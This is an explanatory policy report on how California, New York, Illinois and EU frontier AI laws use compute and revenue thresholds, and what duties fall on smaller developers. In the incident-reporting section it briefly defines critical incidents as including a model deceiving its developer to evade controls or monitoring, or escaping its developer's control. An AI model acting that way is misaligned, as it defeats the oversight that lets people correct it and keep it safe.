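# How AI regulation treats smaller and newer frontier developers

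## How can a rule for AI developers take account of their size?

Developers build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and adjust the numbers inside the model (its parameters). The most capable models are called frontier models. They write software and answer expert questions, and governments fear that some could also help a user carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Several jurisdictions have passed laws that bind the companies training frontier models. Those companies range from some of the richest firms in the world to laboratories a year or two old with nothing on sale.

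A law needs a threshold to treat smaller developers differently from larger ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. Thresholds are common in older law. US wage law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve gives extra attention to banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

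The thresholds in today's AI laws go back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It told companies to notify the federal government of any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and what they had found in red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses. No model that existed at the time had been trained with enough compute to reach the general threshold, and as late as July 2024 no developer had officially reported one that exceeded it (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but US state laws still use the 10^26 threshold. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25.

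### Three kinds of small developer

Small AI developers can have very little in common. One kind is the well-funded laboratory, which has few staff and little or no revenue but enough investor money to train models near the frontier. Inflection AI, a startup founded in 2022, is an early example. In July 2024 its Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU with an officially reported training run above 10^25 operations, although outsiders estimated that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had also exceeded that level. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run. They call their rental price rather optimistic, and the figures exclude salaries and the experiments before the final run. Even so, a startup can raise that much long before it sells anything.

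A low-budget follower trains with far less compute than the leading developers and reaches a given level of capability somewhat later. It makes up part of the gap with better algorithms or with distillation (training its model on the outputs of a stronger one). The usual example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, while Meta had used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B.

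Some startups only adapt other companies' models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model a little further on data for a particular job. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of the original training. Under the EU's working test, an adapter takes on the duties of a model provider when it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to a law firm's summary (Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). Most adapters should therefore be well below the threshold.

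An exemption for "small developers" that does not specify which kind it means will cover every kind, including a laboratory whose model is as capable as a large developer's.

### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. It is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, describes two ways to make the estimate. For a large dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, there is a rule of thumb:

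training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is a count of operations per parameter per token: roughly two when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and roughly four when the training procedure works backwards from the error to a correction. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

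This is almost ten times the EU's threshold and 4% below the threshold in the US state laws. Training on another two trillion tokens would put it above the US threshold.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives a usual range of 20% to 60% for that share. At 40%, with chips that peak at 10^15 FLOP per second, the example run would take about 170 days on a cluster the size of Meta's. On 2,048 chips of the same speed it would take more than three and a half years, so no developer with a cluster that small would cross 10^26 FLOP by accident.

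Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate to within 30%. For the example, that margin gives a range of 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold.

Model design affects the compute count more than measurement error does. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues advise counting only the active ones. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, the same 40 trillion tokens would come to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would fall just under the EU's threshold as well.

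A model's compute total also depends on which computation is included. The European Commission generally counts everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even samples the developer discards. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments and, in distillation, the compute used to train the parent model. This last exclusion is important for followers because a distilled model can inherit a good deal from its parent and still have a modest total.

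Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text. They argue that the evidence linking compute to performance concerns that phase, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. This argument is now somewhat weaker. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training, to improve its reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the computing power a model uses while answering have both grown in importance.

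### What else a law can measure

Compute is one of at least seven measures a legislator could use. None of them measures both danger and size, and a regulator could use some much earlier than others.

| Measure | What it stands in for | When a figure exists | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Capability, and roughly the money spent | Before training, as an estimate | Cloud providers, or anyone with the hardware records |
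| Training cost | The developer's means | Before training, as a budget | Accountants, once the law says which costs count |
| Revenue | Ability to pay for compliance; commercial reach | After the accounting year ends | Auditors and tax authorities |
| Research spending | Scale of effort, with or without sales | After the accounting year ends | Auditors, once the law defines research |
| Headcount | Staff available for compliance work | At any time | Labour and tax authorities |
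| Measured capability | Danger, fairly directly | After training | Outside evaluators with access to the model |
| Number of users | Reach, and how far society depends on the model | After release | Mostly the developer; for open-weight models, hardly anyone |

The case for compute rests largely on how early it can be known (third column). A developer has to plan a large run in detail, so it knows the approximate total early. According to Erben and colleagues, the estimate is very uncertain three to twelve months before training, fairly reliable after the small-scale trial runs two to six weeks before, and close to settled in the last days, when the company commits its chips. They propose that developers notify the regulator at that last point, before they have spent most of the money. Capability tests can't be used this early because there is no model to test yet.

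Compute is also hard to game. A company can tune a model to score badly on a particular test, but if it cuts training compute while using the same methods, it gets a weaker model.

The weakness of compute thresholds is that compute is only an indirect indicator of harm. Heim and Koessler describe a series of loose correlations, between compute and a model's error on its training task, between error and capability, and between capability and risk. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, with later tests determining what the developer must do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds.

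Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold protects small firms because only well-resourced ones can afford to cross it. That holds for the adapter and, for now, for most followers, but it doesn't help the funded laboratory, which has bought the compute and may have no compliance staff. Whether a company with $70 million for chips can also afford the lawyers it needs depends on what the law requires.

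A fixed compute threshold also protects smaller developers less over time. The same paper cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so the threshold gets cheaper to cross and firms with less money come into scope. A threshold set in dollars of training cost has the opposite problem, because developers can train larger models each year without crossing it. Better algorithms add to both problems by letting developers reach a given capability with less compute and less money.

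The gap between revenue and research spending is widest at laboratories that run on funding rather than sales. A company that has never sold anything has no revenue, whatever models it has trained, but it may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research. However, a threshold based on research spending would also cover drug companies and carmakers unless it counted only AI research.

### What the California Report recommends

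The fullest official treatment of these choices is a California report whose final version was published in June 2025. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill with a threshold of $100 million in training cost, and asked three scholars (Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes) to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting report took no position on any particular bill.

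The paper sorts thresholds into four families, based on the developer, the cost of the model, the model's own properties or its impact after release. By default, it recommends choosing the family that fits the rule's purpose. A state that wants to encourage young companies can exempt small businesses by headcount or revenue. If it is worried about misuse of a dangerous capability, test results are a better guide. If it is worried about large-scale disruption, it can use the number and type of users.

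Bommasani and colleagues then add three practical checks: when the figure becomes available, whether people can agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can verify it. Timing matters because it makes little sense to demand care over training data from a company that learns it is in scope only after release. On verification, they cite an earlier New York policy on AI as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't.

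Applying the checks to frontier AI, the report cautions against generic measures of the developer. A small organisation can build a very influential model, as DeepSeek did, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might count as small by headcount. The same measures would cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. Compute is a better measure, but the report advises against using it alone in a law. Results of risk evaluations and evidence of impact are closest to what a safety rule is meant to address, but testing methods are unsettled and developers of open-weight models do not know who is using them. Whatever measure a legislature picks, the report recommends that it keep the power to change both the threshold and the measure itself.

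Revenue and headcount are suitable for deciding which startups to shelter but not for finding dangerous models, so a law meant to do both probably needs two thresholds.

### Lines on the model, lines on the firm

A rule can set thresholds for a model's compute, training cost or capability, or for a firm's revenue, research spending or headcount. A law with only a model threshold gives a fifty-person laboratory with little revenue the same duties as Google if both train models above the threshold. Using only a revenue threshold would exempt that laboratory, however capable its model is.

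The US state laws combine a threshold for training compute with one for revenue. A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million has heavier duties. Any threshold based on company size also needs a rule about ownership, because a large company could otherwise avoid the threshold by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. The state laws therefore count the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control.

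A law can also vary how demanding a duty is instead of exempting smaller developers. This is easiest with incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer bears the reporting burden only when something goes wrong, and that the regulator can ask for more paperwork after a more serious incident. Heim and Koessler would apply copyright and privacy duties to every general-purpose model, and ordinary liability and criminal law to everyone, without a compute threshold.

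Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for outside audits, with a basic level for frontier developers generally and a deeper one for those closest to the state of the art. They define the frontier by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best general-purpose ones, so the definition would cover a capable follower that falls below compute and revenue thresholds. They admit that thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, and that a small startup unable to undergo even a basic audit might give up on launching its product.

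## What do California, New York and Illinois ask of a frontier developer below $500 million in revenue?

California, New York and Illinois have frontier-model laws that share most of their wording. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026, the date given in Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, both start on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that replaced the whole text (dates from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

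Most of the duties in all three laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers still have to publish a short factual report with each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading anyone about catastrophic risk. None of the three laws provides for a fine if they fail to do so.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The 10^26 threshold applies to general-purpose models, and all three laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This includes more compute than Heim and Koessler would count, since they would count only pre-training. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces California's wording in *California SB 53* (2025). The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. A reinforcement-learning phase of 4 × 10^24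 FLOP, about 4% of the pre-training compute, would bring its total to the threshold, and any more would take it over.

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations, so it can have duties before it has a finished model. There is no minimum revenue, funding or headcount.

Startups that adapt other companies' models are mostly not covered by these laws. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model, so a startup that lightly fine-tunes a very large open-weight model shouldn't qualify. Illinois's shorter definition is slightly less clear on this point. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the New York law as excluding companies that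 only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

A startup can't avoid these laws by locating elsewhere. The New York law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" even partly in the state, according to New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that all three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research.

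### Duties in each tier

In the table, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, and "smaller" otherwise.

| Duty | Smaller | Large | Differences between the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes | None |
| Report of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | California 15 days; New York and Illinois 72 hours |
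| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about compliance with its own framework | None |
| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers; notice of their rights | Yes | Yes | Not in New York |
| Anonymous internal channel for such reports | No | Yes | Not in New York |
| Published safety framework, which the developer must follow | No | Yes | Illinois only from 2028 |
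| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | No | Yes | Machine-readable in Illinois |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | No | Yes | None |
| Disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | No | Yes | Not in California |
| Yearly independent audit | No | Yes | Illinois only, from 2028 |
| Fines under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

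The basic transparency report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer could fit this on half a page, or can include it in a longer document such as a system card, the technical description that many developers already publish with a model. None of the seven items concerns danger, but a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework.

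The transparency report is due when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment. A smaller developer that keeps a frontier model for its own use therefore doesn't have to produce a report. Only large developers must send the state summaries of risks from internal use, so officials may not know that the smaller developer's model exists.

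A "substantially modified" version of a model needs a new report, but SB 53 does not define the phrase. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial. A smaller developer has no framework and has to judge for itself.

### When a smaller developer has to report an incident

Developers must report critical safety incidents, which the laws define partly in terms of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

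There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model and the model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

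Under the first heading, a laboratory doesn't have to report the theft of its weights unless someone gets hurt as a result. Only the fourth heading covers events that haven't yet caused harm.

California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York gives it 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets a 72-hour deadline. From January 2027, a developer with users in all three states will therefore have to report within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

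The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, to a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests. The states can instead accept reporting under a federal rule if they judge that rule to be at least as strict.

These deadlines run from the time a smaller developer discovers or learns of a problem, and no provision requires it to test its models or monitor their use. The rule on false statements does not require testing either. A developer that has never tested whether its model can help with biological weapons complies if it publishes nothing on the subject. It risks breaking the rule if it announces, without having checked, that the model cannot help with them, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

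### Fines reach only large developers

SB 53's penalty section, 22757.15, applies only to large frontier developers. It covers missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The act's rules on transparency reports, incident reports and false statements bind every frontier developer in California, but it sets no penalty for a smaller developer that breaks them.

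The penalty sections in New York and Illinois also cover only large frontier developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois also penalizes these developers for failing to have an audit.

Both states also charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, but smaller developers should be exempt because the section requires only large frontier developers to file one. The wording leaves some doubt because the charge applies to "any person" who develops or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither statute defines. Read literally, "large" might describe the model rather than the company.

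A duty without a fine still has some legal effect. Each act leaves duties under other laws in place, so a prosecutor could try using general law on deceptive business practices against a laboratory that lied about its model. In California, an employee who tells the attorney general that a transparency report is missing is protected, because the missing report violates the act.

New York could also expand its requirements without new legislation. The amended RAISE Act lets the new office adopt rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, and this power is not limited to large developers. For example, the office could ask every frontier developer for more detail after a critical safety incident, although the Act's penalty section would still cover only large developers.

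### Whistleblowers

In California and Illinois, a frontier developer of any revenue may not use a contract or company policy to stop its safety staff from reporting, or retaliate against them when they do. Employees are protected when they report to the state, federal authorities or managers, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The developer must tell these employees about their rights, either with a notice at work or in writing once a year.

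The whistleblower provisions are the part of California's SB 53 with the most force against a smaller developer, because employees can enforce them in court. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that they let employees sue over retaliation and seek court orders and attorney's fees, whereas the New York and Illinois acts rule out private suits over violations. The employee first has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons anyway.

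The California provisions also cover more models than the rest of SB 53. They define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, so a frontier developer's employee can report a danger from a company model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The whistleblower protections apply only to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In a laboratory of fifty people, that might be one researcher, and a laboratory that has given nobody the job may have no covered employees. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff.

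Illinois's SB 315 adds a line to the state's general Whistleblower Act that forbids an employer, whatever its revenue, to retaliate against someone who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. The bill's penalty section does not mention retaliation.

Large developers in California and Illinois must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this as an Illinois improvement on California, but SB 53 has the same monthly and quarterly requirements in its changes to the Labor Code. New York's act contains no whistleblower provisions, as the paper correctly says.

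### Frameworks, registration and audits above the line

The biggest extra duty for a large developer is to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Because the company writes the framework itself, how strict this duty is depends a good deal on what it chooses to promise.

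New York requires only large developers to register, which they do by filing a disclosure statement. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. The statement lists the company's names, offices and contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. Large developers renew it every two years and share the cost of administering the act. Illinois has nearly the same system but requires renewal every year. Each state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, but neither will have a register of smaller ones.

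Only Illinois requires an independent audit, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the duty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer needs no auditor, however capable its model is. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the framework and transparency rules and assesses its internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

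California passed two laws on auditing in September 2026, and neither changes this. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency must set the criteria and procedures for designating them by 1 January 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets no size threshold for the companies these auditors assess, and it expressly does not require any developer to hire one. It mentions startups only among the groups the agency consults as appropriate.

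SB 813 might still affect smaller developers through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer was audited under one of the law's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The provision applies to companies of every size, but a developer with little money may find it harder to pay for an audit.

AB 1405 became law on the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). CIO Dive, a trade publication, describes it as creating a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, which summarizes a March 2026 draft, auditors would have to enroll with the state and avoid conflicts of interest. Both accounts place the duties on the auditor, and neither mentions a distinction based on the size of the company being audited.

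### Crossing $500 million

The revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company changes tier on 1 January. A laboratory with no affiliates that earns $100 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 would still be below the $500 million threshold if it released a frontier model in June 2027, and would move above it on 1 January 2028.

The company counts as a smaller developer throughout 2027 because its status that year depends on its 2026 revenue. For the June release, it must provide the seven-item report but nothing on risk. If the $700 million comes in evenly, its revenue for the year passes $500 million in mid-September. The same rules still apply to a second model it releases in November, but the company has about three and a half months' warning before its status changes in January.

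On 1 January 2028 the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer:

- California and New York require a published framework that covers its frontier models, including the one from June 2027. Neither law gives a newly large developer extra time. Illinois's framework duty happens to start for everyone on the same day.
- New York and Illinois require a disclosure statement if it wants to keep operating its models there.
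- California and Illinois require the anonymous channel for safety staff.
- Fines become possible for anything it fails to do from then on. If it skipped the seven-item report in June 2027, it was a smaller developer at the time, so on a plain reading of the penalty sections no state can fine it for that later.
- Illinois's audit duty begins 90 days afterwards, on 31 March 2028.

The laboratory doesn't have to add risk summaries to the June 2027 report, because a large developer must publish these when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. If the laboratory leaves the 2027 model unchanged, the public may never get a risk summary specific to that model, though the framework will apply to it. A substantial update in February 2028 would require the full report.

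If the laboratory's revenue drops to $450 million in 2028, it becomes a smaller developer again on 1 January 2029, and these laws no longer require it to keep its framework.

### Whose revenue counts

The $500 million threshold counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which include anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, and companies under common control with it, whether that control is direct or through intermediaries. None of the laws limits the count to revenue from AI products or from sales in the state. A laboratory with $30 million in revenue is therefore a large developer if it belongs to a carmaker with $5 billion. So is a laboratory with $50 million whose majority owner also controls a retailer with $600 million, because their combined revenue is $650 million.

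An investor that owns part of a developer but doesn't control it is not an affiliate. If the same carmaker bought 15% of an independent laboratory and had no power to direct it, the carmaker's $5 billion would not be added to the laboratory's revenue. The money it paid for the shares wouldn't normally count as revenue either, because it is capital. A startup can therefore take a great deal of money from a large technology company and remain in the lower tier.

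Cases in the middle are harder because none of the three acts defines control or attaches a percentage to it. A minority investor that can appoint most of the board, or veto the budget and the choice of chief executive, might count as controlling the company. Outsiders are also poorly placed to check who controls a company. New York and Illinois collect information about owners, but only from companies that already accept that they are large.

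A takeover can move a developer into the upper tier in the middle of a year. The definition is based on the revenue of a developer "together with its affiliates" in the preceding calendar year, and it doesn't require them to have been affiliates at the time. On a plain reading, a laboratory with no sales becomes a large developer on the day it is bought by a company that had $5 billion in revenue the previous year. In Illinois, the audit duty would then begin 90 days later.

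### California's yearly review of the thresholds

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. The department must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update them, but it can't change them itself. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *SB 53*, lawmakers had removed a power for the attorney general to adjust the scope by regulation and replaced it with the yearly report.

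Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats the review mainly as a safeguard against scope creep, because more models will cross 10^26 and more developers will come under the act as computing gets cheaper and investment grows. The statute allows for change in either direction. In its findings, the legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also warns that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

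That first phrase doesn't quite describe the act's relief, because a small company behind the frontier should be under the compute threshold and have no duties anyway. The revenue threshold mainly helps a small company that has already trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the findings contain no separate reason for treating such a company lightly.

The statute gives the department five things to take into account:

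- thresholds in federal law and international standards, with a duty to align with a federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can work out before training or deployment that it falls under a definition
- how simple that is to work out
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three closely match the checks that Bommasani and colleagues recommended. The revenue test is simple. A developer knows by early January which tier it will be in for that year, but when it plans a model for the following year, it may not yet know which tier will apply. Revenue is harder for outsiders to verify, since private companies usually don't publish their accounts.

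The department must also aim for a definition of large frontier developer that covers "well-resourced" ones. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing is well-resourced in the ordinary sense, so the department could recommend another measure alongside revenue, such as research spending or money raised.

So far the California Department of Technology has published the criteria and an online form for comments. It set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for comments and said it might publish them with the senders' names. A state register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report from the department in August 2026.

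New York's office will begin recommending changes in January 2028, and Illinois's agency in January 2029. If California's legislature changes its threshold first, a lab could count as a large developer in one state and a smaller one in the other two.

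## Why did the state laws settle on revenue as the test of size?

The first frontier AI bills in California and New York measured a developer's size by its spending on training, but both states now use revenue. A California committee added a revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025 to spare startups, and lawmakers raised the threshold that September to meet opponents' objections. New York adopted California's test in March 2026. None of the official reasons for these changes concerns how dangerous a model is.

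| Text | Who had the main duties | Which of their models counted |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, September 2024 (vetoed) | Anyone who trained a model with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Models over both thresholds, and heavily fine-tuned versions |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 | Anyone who spent over $100 million in total on such models, and over $5 million on one | Models over both thresholds, and any model distilled from one |
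| RAISE Act, June 2025 (passed) | Anyone who spent over $100 million in total on such models | The same, but distilled models only if they cost over $5 million |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Anyone who trained a model with over 10^26 operations | All its general-purpose models, unless it explained why one posed no material risk |
| SB 53, committee amendments, July 2025 | The same, if revenue was over $100 million | The same |
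| SB 53, September 2025 | The same, if revenue including affiliates was over $500 million | Models over 10^26 operations |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 did not consider a company's revenue or number of staff. A fifty-person laboratory that spent $100 million on a training run had the same duties as Google. It had to have a safety protocol before training began, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Only the fines varied with scale. They were capped at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones, which came to $10 million and $30 million for a model that had just reached the cost threshold.

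The cost condition was probably stricter than the compute condition. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million.

The bill had a separate rule for startups that adapt other companies' models. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. At the same rental price, that much compute would cost about $21 million, far more than most companies spend on adapting a model.

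In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

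Newsom's point about small models is an argument against any threshold based on scale, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, has two. The law partly addresses his other complaint, because it mostly requires disclosure and does not forbid developers from releasing models.

### How revenue entered SB 53

In early July 2025, SB 53's only threshold was based on compute. Its findings stated that a threshold of 10^26 operations covered only "highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars on models.

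The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill on 16 July, added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, and struck out that finding. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee's analysis for the hearing, says the change would avoid over-burdening smaller startups. The analysis takes the figure from a transparency proposal published nine days before the hearing by Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate.

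The analysis justifies a second threshold by quoting Bommasani and colleagues, who advised using compute only as an initial filter for companies that might need closer scrutiny. In the same passage, they wrote that monetary cost is difficult to calibrate across developers, which is a reason not to return to SB 1047's test. But they also cautioned against generic measures of the developer, and revenue is one. They wanted the later stage to examine risk more closely, whereas the committee used it to exclude companies with low sales.

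Lawmakers raised the figure to $500 million in early September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among about a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no separate reason for choosing $500 million. But its analysis explains the two tiers, which put stricter duties on better-resourced developers and kept a baseline for everyone else.

The September changes added duties for some small developers. Under the July amendments, a company with a 10^26 model and less than $100 million in revenue had no duties under the bill. The new lower tier required it to produce a short transparency report, report incidents and follow whistleblower rules. Companies with between $100 million and $500 million in revenue gained, because they moved from the full set of duties to the lighter one. A company whose revenue doubles every year would cross that range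 in a little over two years.

The July wording counted only the revenue of the "person" that trained the model. The September text added the revenue of affiliates.

Two other changes in the same package affected how the law treats size:

- **Audits.** The July amendments required a yearly independent audit from 2030, which gave the new auditing industry about four years to grow. The duty would have applied to every covered developer with more than $100 million in revenue. The September text has no audit duty for anyone.
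- **The power to change the definition.** The July text let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The committee's analysis said that the new definition could draw on a model's capabilities or a developer's "monetary resources", so it might have covered a rich laboratory with no sales. The September text replaced this power with the Department of Technology's yearly review.

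Even under the July text, the attorney general could not have extended the law to every small developer. If companies with fewer resources, or companies well behind the frontier, turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to send the legislature a proposal for managing it, and only a new law could have brought those companies into the definition.

Some of the strongest criticism of the revenue test came from three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. They argued in a joint letter that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They pointed to DeepSeek and quoted the warning from Bommasani and colleagues about measures of the developer. Large technology companies belong to these groups and had a commercial interest in having smaller rivals covered. The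 objection still has force, because it applies to companies that have already trained a model above the compute threshold.

Anthropic defended the exemption in its letter of support, saying that smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models". This is probably true of small companies in general, but not of those the revenue test helps.

### Two findings that point in different directions

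The order of drafting helps to explain why SB 53's findings both warn against "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and concede that such companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future. Both findings seem to date from the version with only a compute threshold. That version exempted small companies only if they trained smaller models, so the two findings fitted together fairly well. Legislators could leave these companies alone for now and regulate them later if their models became dangerous. The revenue test then lightened the duties of small companies at the frontier, and the findings stayed in the bill.

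### How New York changed its test

New York's bill began closer to SB 1047. The March 2025 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to a developer that had spent more than $5 million in compute on one frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model.

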